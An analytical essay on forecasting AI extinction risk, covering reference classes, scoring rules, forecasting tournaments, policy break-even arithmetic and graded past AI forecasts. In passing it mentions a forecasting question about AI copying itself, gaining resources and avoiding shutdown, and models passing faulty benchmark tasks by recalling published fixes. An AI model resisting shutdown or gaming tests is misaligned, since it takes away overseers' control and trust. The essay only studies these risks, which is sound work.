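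**No reference class.** An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. These drivers are the reference class, the past cases used to estimate how likely a new event is. Choosing the class always takes judgement, but for car insurance the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. For extinction through AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents causing mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps to estimate how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

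The 2023 project supports them. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, has often led to the extinction of other species, such as large mammals on most continents. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Both comparisons are reasonable, and the choice between them largely determines the answer.

The blogger Scott Alexander has defended giving probabilities for unique events, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that nothing is wrong with this in principle. Every event is unique in some respects. Governments also have to plan for a war in which one side might use nuclear weapons, although they have been used in only one war. Such a plan depends on a judgement about how likely that is, and leaving out the number makes the judgement harder for others to see and dispute.

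That is a good defence of stating probabilities, but it doesn't make them accurate. A better reply to the policy argument is that if nobody can justify an estimate of 10% without a reference class, nobody can justify "negligible" either. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. This is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, as another reader of their essay objected.

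**No reliable theory.** A good theory can make it possible to estimate the probability of an event without past cases. For asteroids, scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Even if we could work out from the brain how much computing human-level AI needs, that wouldn't show whether people would lose control of it.

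Defenders of quantification reply that a rough analysis can be better than a guess. An analyst can separate the probability that a disaster begins from the probability that it becomes severe enough to end civilisation, and study each with different evidence. This takes more work than asking experts for one number, but it lets critics see which part they disagree with.

Splitting the problem into steps can also produce almost any answer, even when no single step looks extreme. The sceptics in the 2023 project argued that extinction requires many things to go wrong, while the worried group argued that survival requires many things to go right. Suppose extinction takes seven steps, each with a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The probability of extinction is 0.5⁷, or 0.8%. Now suppose survival takes seven successes, each with a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The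 probability of survival is 0.9⁷, or 48%, so the risk of extinction is 52%. A reader can test such a calculation by writing the opposite list before believing the result.

Theories can also be wrong, and for tiny risks the chance of error may matter more than the theory's estimate. If a theory puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it is badly mistaken and the true risk is 10%, the overall probability is about 0.1%, a thousand times the theory's estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no theory can supply that 1%, so anyone who allows for error has to guess. They are right, so a confident estimate of one in a million is as hard to defend as a confident estimate of 20%.

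The remaining kind of estimate is a subjective probability. Forecasters can ask others to trust it because of their record, but their skill at predicting extinction can't be measured. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction through AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, with a median of 3%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found much the same speculation about superintelligent machines that anyone might offer, and no quantitative models.

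Track records on ordinary questions may not help us choose between these people, because the skill may not carry over to predicting extinction. We wouldn't believe a forecaster who predicted, without evidence, that aliens will land next year, even if she had called every recent election correctly. We also can't wait until 2100 to score the forecasts, so the organisers of the 2022 tournament rewarded people for predicting one another's answers. This method has worked well on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, but when evidence is scarce, the easiest way to predict other people's answers may be to stay close to the last published median.

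Short-term forecasts about AI provide a partial check on people who estimate the risk of extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor endorse forecasts of that kind. Someone who is repeatedly surprised by AI progress has probably misunderstood something about it. But two people can be equally good at predicting what AI will do in 2030 and still disagree about whether it will cause human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much to trust a group's forecasts for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 prove right.

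### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor add a mathematical reason why a track record can't help. They compare two forecasters, F and G. F always states the true probability of an event. G does the same, but never goes below 1%. True probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two differ on only one event in a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a 95% chance of F getting the better score would require on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that a habit of overestimating rare events is "simply empirically undetectable".

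We can check this. Let ε be G's minimum of 0.01. When an event's true probability p is below ε, G's expected Brier score is worse than F's by (ε − p)². Averaged over all events, F's advantage is

> ∫₀^ε (ε − p)² dp = ε³/3, or about 0.00000033 per forecast

With the logarithmic score, the same method gives about ε²/4, or 0.000025. Luck affects each score far more than this, with a variance across events of about 0.04 for the Brier score and 0.25 for the logarithmic score.

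The essay's calculation assumes that F and G judge different events, so that one of them may simply get easier questions. The number of forecasts each must make is then

> N ≈ 2 × 1.645² × variance / advantage²

where 1.645 is the value for a one-sided probability of 95%. This gives about 2 billion for the logarithmic score and 2 trillion for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor's figure for the logarithmic score is even too low, because they left out constant factors and wanted only a rough size.

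But there is no need to give F and G different events. Tournaments can put the same questions to everyone. The two then get identical scores on 99% of the events, and luck on those cancels out. Only the variance of the difference between their scores matters, which is about ε⁴/3 for the Brier score and ε²/4 for the logarithmic score. The factor of 2 also disappears, so that

> Brier: N ≈ 1.645² × (ε⁴/3) / (ε³/3)² = 1.645² × 3/ε² ≈ 81,000
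>
> Logarithmic: N ≈ 1.645² × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² = 1.645² × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000

| Forecasts needed | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F and G judge different events | about 2 billion | about 2 trillion |
| F and G judge the same events | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |
| of these, events on which they differ | about 1,080 | about 810 |

An organiser who wanted to catch G could skip the events on which the two agree and ask only about unlikely events, of which around a thousand would be enough. The approximation is rough because only about five of the thousand would happen, but a somewhat larger set would fix that.

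A larger exaggeration is easier to catch. If G gives a 1% probability to events that really have a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none of 300 such independent events will happen. If the true probability were 1%, the chance of none happening would be only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰).

So overestimates of rare events are detectable, though an ordinary tournament would probably miss them. If true probabilities are spread as in the thought experiment, F and G differ on only about five questions in a tournament of 500. Overestimates are even harder to detect at lower probabilities. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 events, none of which happen. A thousand questions about unlikely events in elections, epidemics and share prices would show who is good at forecasting those, but no scoring rule can show whether that skill carries over to human extinction,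 which is the reference class problem again.

### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect inflated estimates. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and somebody who believes this may reasonably fear that the change will be for the worse. Among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. The forecasting community overlaps with groups that worry about existential risk, so it may attract people who are already worried.

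These pressures are plausible, but the essay deliberately leaves out pressures that could make estimates too low. Narayanan and Kapoor find those less persuasive, and they argue that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. That may be a good rule for legislators, but we can't use it to judge whether 3% is too high, because that requires weighing the biases on both sides.

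Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from scoring is weaker. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, so they infer that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of her range. But her best answer is the mean, as they explain in a footnote. Suppose she thinks the risk is equally likely to be one in a million or 1%. She should state the mean, about 0.5%, even though it is close to her upper figure, just as someone who doesn't know which of two coins will be flipped should average their chances of heads. A person may state a p(doom) of 1% because she is 90% sure that there is hardly any danger and thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is one in ten.

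Narayanan and Kapoor have a better case when they describe how the numbers are later used. Lina Khan, then chair of the American Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. The two would reserve that label for someone with a number about a thousand times lower. Putting a number on a vague fear helps nobody if officials then treat the number as a vague fear.

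### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's CSET proposes that governments ask for more than a probability. He separates randomness from ignorance. He imagines that we have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and asks how strongly we should expect a star.

There are three defensible answers. Only one of the six sides certainly has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls the belief. One of the three sides we have seen has a star, so a natural estimate of the probability is 1/3. Only two sides certainly have no star, so the evidence does not rule out a star on the other four, and the plausibility is 4/6.

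An expert's view can be written in the same way as [C, N, I]. C is certainty that the catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it will not, I is ignorance, and the three add up to 1. The rules are

> belief = C
>
> plausibility = C + I = 1 − N
>
> probability = C / (C + N)

For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] and the probability is (1/6)/(3/6), or 1/3. Now take two experts who both state a p(doom) of 25%:

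| Triplet | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25/1 = 25% | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.001/0.004 = 25% | 0.997 |

Two experts can both put the probability of catastrophe at 25% for different reasons. One claims to know everything relevant and thinks the outcome is a matter of chance, with catastrophe happening one time in four. The other knows almost nothing and thinks the little evidence available is three to one against catastrophe. A policymaker should treat these experts very differently, because more research can't change the first one's estimate but could move the second's almost anywhere.

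That distinction is useful, and officials can easily ask the two questions Lohn wants them to add: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it will not? But the ignorant expert's 25% depends on the ratio of two tiny quantities. If C were 0.002 instead of 0.001, the probability would be 40%. It also depends on Lohn's rule for turning a triplet into a probability, which is only one option. Dividing the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give this expert a probability of almost 50%.

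Combining experts makes this worse. In Lohn's example, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If their remaining weight represents ignorance, the combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%. If it represents certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict between them. One standard rule discards the conflict and rescales, which gives a belief of 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Another counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Lohn admits that this variation is an important shortcoming, and that belief and plausibility, like probability, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable".

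Plausibility is also easy to misuse. Anyone who knows little about a subject has to assign a high plausibility, so a campaigner could truthfully report that an expert considers extinction "99.7% plausible" even if that number mostly measured how little the expert knows. Lohn recognizes that large plausibility numbers could lead to more aggressive policies.

### Two months of argument

After the 2022 tournament, some readers, including Scott Alexander, suspected that the sceptics hadn't understood the case for worrying. Alexander doubted that even a smart person could absorb it in a couple of months while discussing a dozen other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute designed the 2023 project partly to test this suspicion. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds.

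The organisers recruited 11 sceptics who had put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament, nine of them superforecasters. They also recruited 11 worried people, mostly on the advice of staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The sceptics read an introduction to the worried side's arguments and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Everyone debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on these activities, and the median worried participant spent 31.

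| Probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

By the end, each side could state the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. Their estimates still differed by a factor of more than 160. Part of the small convergence came from news of GPT-4's release and of governments starting to respond.

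The organisers chose these people because they disagreed, so 20% and 0.12% don't represent the views of experts or forecasters in general. Estimates also varied within each group. The most worried sceptic's estimate of 2% was far closer to the 2.4% given by the least worried member of the other group than to most sceptics' estimates.

In the discussion under the Institute's announcement, one commenter responded to the sceptics' refusal to change their views by arguing that if a long argument fails to persuade careful people with good forecasting records, this is a bad sign for the argument. A participant from the project replied that the organisers had picked these forecasters for their scepticism. That weakens the commenter's point a good deal, but the sceptics still had ample opportunity to change their minds during 80 hours of reading and debate.

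### Questions that divided the groups

The participants and organisers collected about 250 ideas for events that could settle part of the dispute, nearly all by 2030, and turned the best into forecasting questions. For each question, participants gave the chance of the event and their p(doom) if it happened. The table shows group medians for some of these questions. Alignment researchers, mentioned in the third row, try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

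| Event by 2030 | Chance: sceptics | Chance: worried | P(doom) if it happens: sceptics | P(doom) if it happens: worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| AI kills people in two separate events, with growing death tolls | 0.25% | 5% | 1.3% | 17% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own p(doom) | 3% | 20% | 0.10% | 6% |
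| The median superforecaster puts extinction through AI at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.20% | 40% |
| The American economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 10% | 25% | 0.10% | 25% |

METR's question was among the best for narrowing the gap between the two sides. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but said that a demonstration of such abilities would raise their estimate tenfold. The worried group would be somewhat reassured if years passed without one. For a typical pair from opposite sides, the organisers expected the answer to shrink the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Economic growth, which people often bring up in this debate, made no difference to the estimate of the median member of either group.

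Some of this stubbornness is arithmetic. A person's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If a sceptic now at 0.1% thinks there is a chance k that she will end up at 1% or higher, then

> k × 1% ≤ 0.1%, so k ≤ 10%

She can be completely open to evidence and still expect, nine times out of ten, to stay below 1%.

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and alignment researchers for the worried group. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that participants would take such a change as a sign of new information. Loyalty to one's own side could also explain it. Either way, the estimates within a group are less independent of each other than the group's size suggests.

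The answers were also unstable. In a version that took about ten minutes, the worried group's median p(doom) was 37% if AI killed growing numbers of people and about 23% if it didn't. In a similar version that took about an hour, the medians were 17% and about 23%. This kind of event therefore raised the median in one version and lowered it in the other, perhaps because a disaster can both reveal a danger and provoke a response.

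The organisers think the remaining disagreement comes from long-term expectations and general outlook. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Many sceptics expected very powerful AI this century but thought that killing everyone would stay difficult and that society would react in time, and no event before 2030 can settle whether they are right.

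### When a decision depends on the number

One of the sceptics wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying and a 25% chance should lead to the same policy, because both are "too damn high". For some policies this is right. Suppose a policy reduces the risk by a fraction r of its present value p, and the disaster would kill D people. The expected number of lives saved is

> p × r × D

Suppose a catastrophe would kill 5 billion people, roughly 60% of humanity, and a $10 billion programme of testing and security would remove one thousandth of the risk. If the probability of catastrophe is 20%, the programme saves a million lives in expectation, at $10,000 each. At 1%, it saves 50,000, at $200,000 each. A government willing to pay $1 million to save a life should fund the programme in both cases, so the dispute between 1% and 20% doesn't affect its decision. At 0.12%, the cost per life rises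 to about $1.7 million, and the same government should not fund it.

Now consider a ten-year worldwide halt to advanced AI. Suppose that it would halve the risk but delay medical advances that would have saved 10 million lives a year, or 100 million in all. At 20%, the halt saves 500 million lives in expectation and is well worth it. At 1%, it saves 25 million and costs four times as many. The two sides balance at

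> p = 100 million / (0.5 × 5 billion) = 4%

All the inputs here are invented, and the assumption that a halt would halve the risk is as uncertain as p. If a halt removed only a tenth of the risk, the break-even point would be 20%. If it let less careful developers take the lead and so increased the risk, no p(doom) could justify it. Advocates who cite only a high p(doom) and opponents who cite only a low one therefore both leave out how much a halt would change the risk.

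Counting everyone who might ever live would make D so large that almost any p above zero would justify almost any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. The exact probability again stops mattering, but there is also no longer any limit on what a government may do. The same reasoning would support both a policy and its opposite if each had some small chance of preventing extinction.

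Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The testing programme may be one such policy, since better security also helps against ordinary hackers. But as one of their readers objected, a policy chosen only because it is harmless at low risk may be far too weak at high risk. The choice is harder for expensive measures like the halt, which would be worth taking at a 20% risk but not at 1%. It depends on the part of the estimate that nobody has been able to justify, so a government would do better to ask what evidence would move its estimate across the 4% line than to pick whose p(doom) to believe.

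## How past forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet score a forecast of extinction by 2100, but the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk also asked about nearer events. By mid-2025, the Institute had the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts of the 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons.

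### The 2022 tournament

AI did better than most participants expected. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The table shows the probability each group had given to this result and to three benchmark results.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
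| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% gets 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. One such surprise doesn't prove bad calibration, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 43. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they aren't fully independent, since whatever made language models better at one of these tests probably helped with the others.

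The participants overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their error on AI. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts were closer than superforecasters on AI but further off on carbon capture. They may expect fast progress in their own fields, which would explain both results.

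The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of the participants.

But individual participants failed to beat two very simple methods, which were to assume that nothing changes and to extend the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. On such questions, knowing more can even make a forecast worse. An expert can think of many reasons why a trend might break, and if she adjusts her forecast for each one, she will usually move it away from the right answer. How well the simple methods do also depends on the mix of questions. Anyone who assumed in 2022 that AI's benchmark scores would stay the same would have done terribly on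 questions about those scores.

The participants' median forecasts were much more accurate than the typical individual's, by about one standard deviation, because individual errors partly cancel out. Suppose that all forecasters share an error b, and that each also has an independent error with variance σ². The expected squared error is then

> one forecaster: b² + σ²
>
> average of n forecasters: b² + σ²/n

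If the shared bias b is 10 percentage points and the spread of individual errors σ is 20, the typical error is about 22 points for one person and about 10 for the average of a hundred people. Adding more people can't bring it below 10. The formula is for the mean, but the median works similarly. Combining forecasts couldn't correct the error on the Olympiad question because most people made the same mistake. Overall, the median forecasts did not clearly beat trend extrapolation.

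The Institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose views on extinction to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and those views were all close to zero. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the tournament's median probability of human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. The two groups scored about the same on the resolved questions, so their records give no reason to prefer either number.

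A weak correlation could still exist. With 169 people, chance can shift a correlation by about 0.15 in either direction, and an accuracy score based on 38 questions is noisy, which makes any real correlation look weaker. The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

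### Forecasts for 2025

Errors were smaller in a survey by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people predicted what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human experts' level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
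| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (short computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters looked only one year ahead, while the tournament's participants looked up to three years ahead and started before ChatGPT existed. They also had recent scores to extrapolate from. OpenAI's o3 model had just raised several records, and the scores in the table include it. Most of the forecasters already believed in fast progress, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Forecasts from a group like that would have looked bad if progress had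 stalled, but progress that year was fast.

The near-perfect median forecast for FrontierMath was also partly luck. Forecasts made before o3's release were about 30% too low and later ones about 10% too high, so the errors partly cancelled out. The Epoch AI researcher who wrote the review had predicted in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50%, and attributes that mistake partly to reading too much into o3.

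If the faulty tasks that OpenAI later found in SWE-bench Verified were unsolvable, an honest programmer could score at most about 84%, which is below the median forecast of 88%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had held scores down, because 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one model. But models can pass faulty tasks, for example by remembering the published fix, so the 87% figure is compatible with the 84% limit.

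The forecasters did worse where they had no benchmark to extrapolate. Revenue was nearly twice what they expected. The starting figure they saw was out of date, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents' ranges topped out at threefold growth, which would have given only $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion.

They also expected more than three times as much public concern about technology as the polls found. Three quarters of them gave at least a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, and some expected job losses and safety fears to alarm the public quickly. People who worry about AI apparently overestimated how soon others would share their concern.

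Other questions depended on OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks rose to "high", which the median forecaster had given a 30% chance. A similar question about persuasion could not be scored because OpenAI removed that category during the year, a problem that can affect any forecast that relies on a company's own risk scale.

As in the tournament, people's views of the distant future had little relation to their accuracy. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 did slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

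### The experts on FrontierMath

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel to forecast the highest score any AI model would reach on Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert predicted 31% by the end of 2025, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030.

According to Epoch AI, the score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. That was well above the median forecast but just within the range the typical expert considered likely, which had an upper quartile of 41.3%. In 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 87%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. That score exceeded the median expert's forecast for 2030 more than four years early.

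The 87% doesn't strictly settle the question, because Fable 5 was tested on the corrected version of the benchmark, while the panel's resolution criterion specifies the problems as they stood in April 2025. If Epoch AI changes the problems, the Institute has to arrange a test on the original set. If that is impossible, the Institute decides the outcome with the help of at least three outside experts.

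The experts' forecast could look too high or too low depending on which version of the problem set is used. Epoch AI's audit corrected or removed 147 problems, 128 of them among the 300 in Tiers 1–3. If no model could get credit for those 128, the highest possible score on the original set would be 57%, and the experts' forecast of 75% for 2030 would be too high even if AI could solve every sound problem. The real ceiling is probably somewhat higher, because some of the errors may not have affected the answer. The corrected set is a better test of what the experts were trying to predict, and on that set their forecast was too low.

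The 98% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra doesn't count toward the criterion because it is a Tier 4 score, and the question excludes Tier 4.

The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion about a later round of questions, writing in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

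Bettors did better than the panel on the first three tiers. In July 2025, the odds on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on forecasts, implied a 57% chance that AI would reach 80% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 (*By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*). But bettors were badly wrong about Tier 4. In February 2026 they gave only a 4% chance that the best score would reach 90% that year (*What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31*), and Astra passed that level in September. This market counts results on an updated version of comparable difficulty, so the correction that complicates the panel's question doesn't affect it.

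### Individual speakers

Well-known people rarely submit their forecasts to a tournament, but we can still ask the same questions about each forecast: what exactly did the person predict, by when, what would count as success, and what happened?

| Speaker | Forecast | Deadline | Test given in advance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | none | false for code in general |
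| Elon Musk, December 2024 | AI "will superset the intelligence of any single human" | end of 2025 | none | false on any demanding reading |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | *AI 2027* | month by month | numbers for some events | behind schedule |
| Paul Christiano, November 2021 | 8% chance that an AI "gets gold" at the Olympiad | the 2025 contest | the medal threshold | it happened |
| A mathematician on the LEAP panel, 2025 | "deeply skeptical of LLMs ever being able to excel at complex math" | none | none | very hard to defend after 2026 |

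Amodei, speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, gave the period as three to six months but didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant code in general, he was clearly wrong, since even Google put its share at only 50% that autumn. In October 2025 he said the forecast had come true at Anthropic and at some companies it works with, a much easier test that he chose after the deadline. Even at Anthropic, whether it came true depends on how the code is counted, and he never specified that. The company's figure for merged code was still only "over 80%" eight months after the deadline, while broader counts give higher figures.

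**Musk** called his forecast "increasingly likely", which isn't a probability. The forecast was already true when he wrote it if it means that AI beats a person at some mental tasks, but it was false at the end of 2025 if it means that AI can do everything any one person can. During 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 still completed only about one in five of the long computer tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. In September 2026, nine months after Musk's deadline, Astra was more efficient than the median human tester in ARC Prize's puzzle games, but those are only one kind of game.

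In January 2026, Musk said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and no later than 2027. Good forecasters should change their dates in response to evidence. Doing so distorts the record only if listeners forget the earlier date and credit him with whichever one turns out right. The same post from December 2024 also made a much bolder claim, giving a probability of "~100%" that AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. If that doesn't happen, the forecast will get close to the worst possible score.

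The AI Futures Project deserves credit for grading *AI 2027* at all. It first estimated that events had moved at about 65% of the story's pace, and later at about 75%. In the story, AI is superintelligent by the end of 2027, 32 months after publication. Reaching that stage would take 49 months at 65% of the story's pace, which gives May 2029, or 43 months at 75%, which gives late 2028.

The calculation assumes that the rest of the story would be slower by the same factor. But the story depends on AI speeding up AI research, and a good grade on benchmarks in 2025 is weak evidence about whether that will happen. The grade also depends on which predictions the group counts and how it converts them into a pace. For example, *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best score at the end of the year was 80.9%. Progress looks slower than predicted on this measure,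 but faulty tasks in the benchmark may explain some of the shortfall. An outside grader with the same list could weigh such cases differently, so it would be better if the group didn't grade itself.

**Christiano**, a risk advocate, underestimated AI with his 8% forecast. He gave it in a public exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, another prominent advocate, who put at least 16% on a similar event. The 8% forecast has a Brier score of 0.85, close to that of the tournament's experts. Christiano also gave 4% to a harder event, an AI solving the contest's hardest problem by 2025. This forecast did well, because the systems that reached gold level in July 2025 failed to solve it. Someone could make his record look bad by quoting only the 8%, or good by quoting only the 4%.

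The mathematician's sentence comes from the panel's anonymous written explanations. The word "ever" makes it a prediction about all future language models, and Fable 5's 87% makes it look wrong after about a year. The mathematician could reply that FrontierMath problems require answers that a program can check rather than new theories, or that the latest systems are more than language models. Without a definition of "excel", no result can fully refute those replies. The median expert's 75% was also too cautious, but we can measure its error.

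These five cases are not a fair sample of anyone's forecasts, because people remember striking hits and misses and forget the rest. If a thousand people each predict ten events by flipping a coin, on average about one of them will get all ten right and about ten will get nine. The perfect record may look like skill even though it came from chance. To judge that forecaster, we would need the complete list of her forecasts, written down before the events, and some idea of how many other people were guessing.

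### How many forecasts make a record

The number of forecasts we need depends on how large a difference in skill we want to detect. Suppose that two people forecast the same independent events, each of which has a true probability p. One always states p, and the other is always off by d. The better forecaster's expected advantage in Brier score is d² per question, and luck gives that difference a variance of 4d²p(1 − p). For a 95% chance that she comes out ahead, the number of questions must be about

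> N ≈ 1.645² × 4p(1 − p) / d²

With p = 0.7, this gives:

| The weaker forecaster's error, d | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 20 percentage points (always says 50%) | 57 |
| 10 points | 227 |
| 5 points | 909 |

A few dozen resolved forecasts can distinguish a skilled forecaster from somebody who always answers 50%, but ranking two competent forecasters takes hundreds. For example, according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), the forecasting website Metaculus has compared groups of about ten professional forecasters with its best AI systems on around 100 questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* covers four quarterly rounds of these comparisons. The professionals were ahead overall, but in one round the gap was too small to rule out chance.

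Related questions count for less. If the results of n questions have an average correlation of r, they provide about as much information as

> n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent questions. With a correlation of only 0.1, the tournament's 38 questions would be worth about eight. In the survey for 2025, respondents gave 906 ranges that were supposed to contain the result 80% of the time, and about 77% did. That looks like good calibration based on a large sample, but all 906 ranges were about the same seven results. On revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the result.

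Amodei, Musk and most other public speakers have made only a handful of forecasts precise enough to score. One clear miss is reason to discount that person's next confident date, but it can't show whether Musk is a worse forecaster than Amodei. The LEAP panel is one of the few projects that could build a proper track record for people in the field. It asks roughly six questions a month, so it would need more than three years just to ask the 227 in the table, and many of its questions don't resolve until 2030 or 2040.

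## Conflicts of interest and checks on them

Few people who speak about AI in public have a track record, so listeners often judge them by what they stand to gain. A speaker has a conflict of interest when what listeners believe could affect the speaker's money, career or cause. This differs from bias, a tendency to err in one direction, and from dishonesty, saying something one believes to be false.

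Critics of AI figures often point to a conflict of interest and then talk as if they had proved dishonesty, which requires different evidence. A surgeon paid per operation, for example, has a conflict of interest even if all her patients need surgery. She is biased if she recommends surgery too often, which she may do without noticing. She is dishonest only if she recommends an operation that she knows the patient doesn't need. Her fee schedule is enough to establish the conflict. Establishing bias requires comparing her advice with other surgeons' advice or with what happened to her patients, and establishing dishonesty requires finding out what she knew.

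### Who gains what

High scores and fast growth help AI companies sell products to customers and shares to investors. The companies also want favourable rules, which can mean few rules or rules that rivals find harder to follow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, have argued that the future will be safer if many people have access to powerful AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). They may be right, but their argument also supports selling OpenAI's products to as many people as possible.

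Advocates depend on donations and on their standing among people who share their cause. A group founded to prevent human extinction from AI would lose its purpose if the risk turned out to be negligible. Many advocates could earn more elsewhere, which suggests they are sincere, but sincere people can still be biased.

Sceptics can have conflicts of interest because they have audiences to please and sometimes products to sell. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a book called *AI Snake Oil*, and readers who bought it for its title expect them to criticise AI companies. Good Judgment, a firm that sells forecasts made by people, disputes claims that AI forecasts as well as people do.

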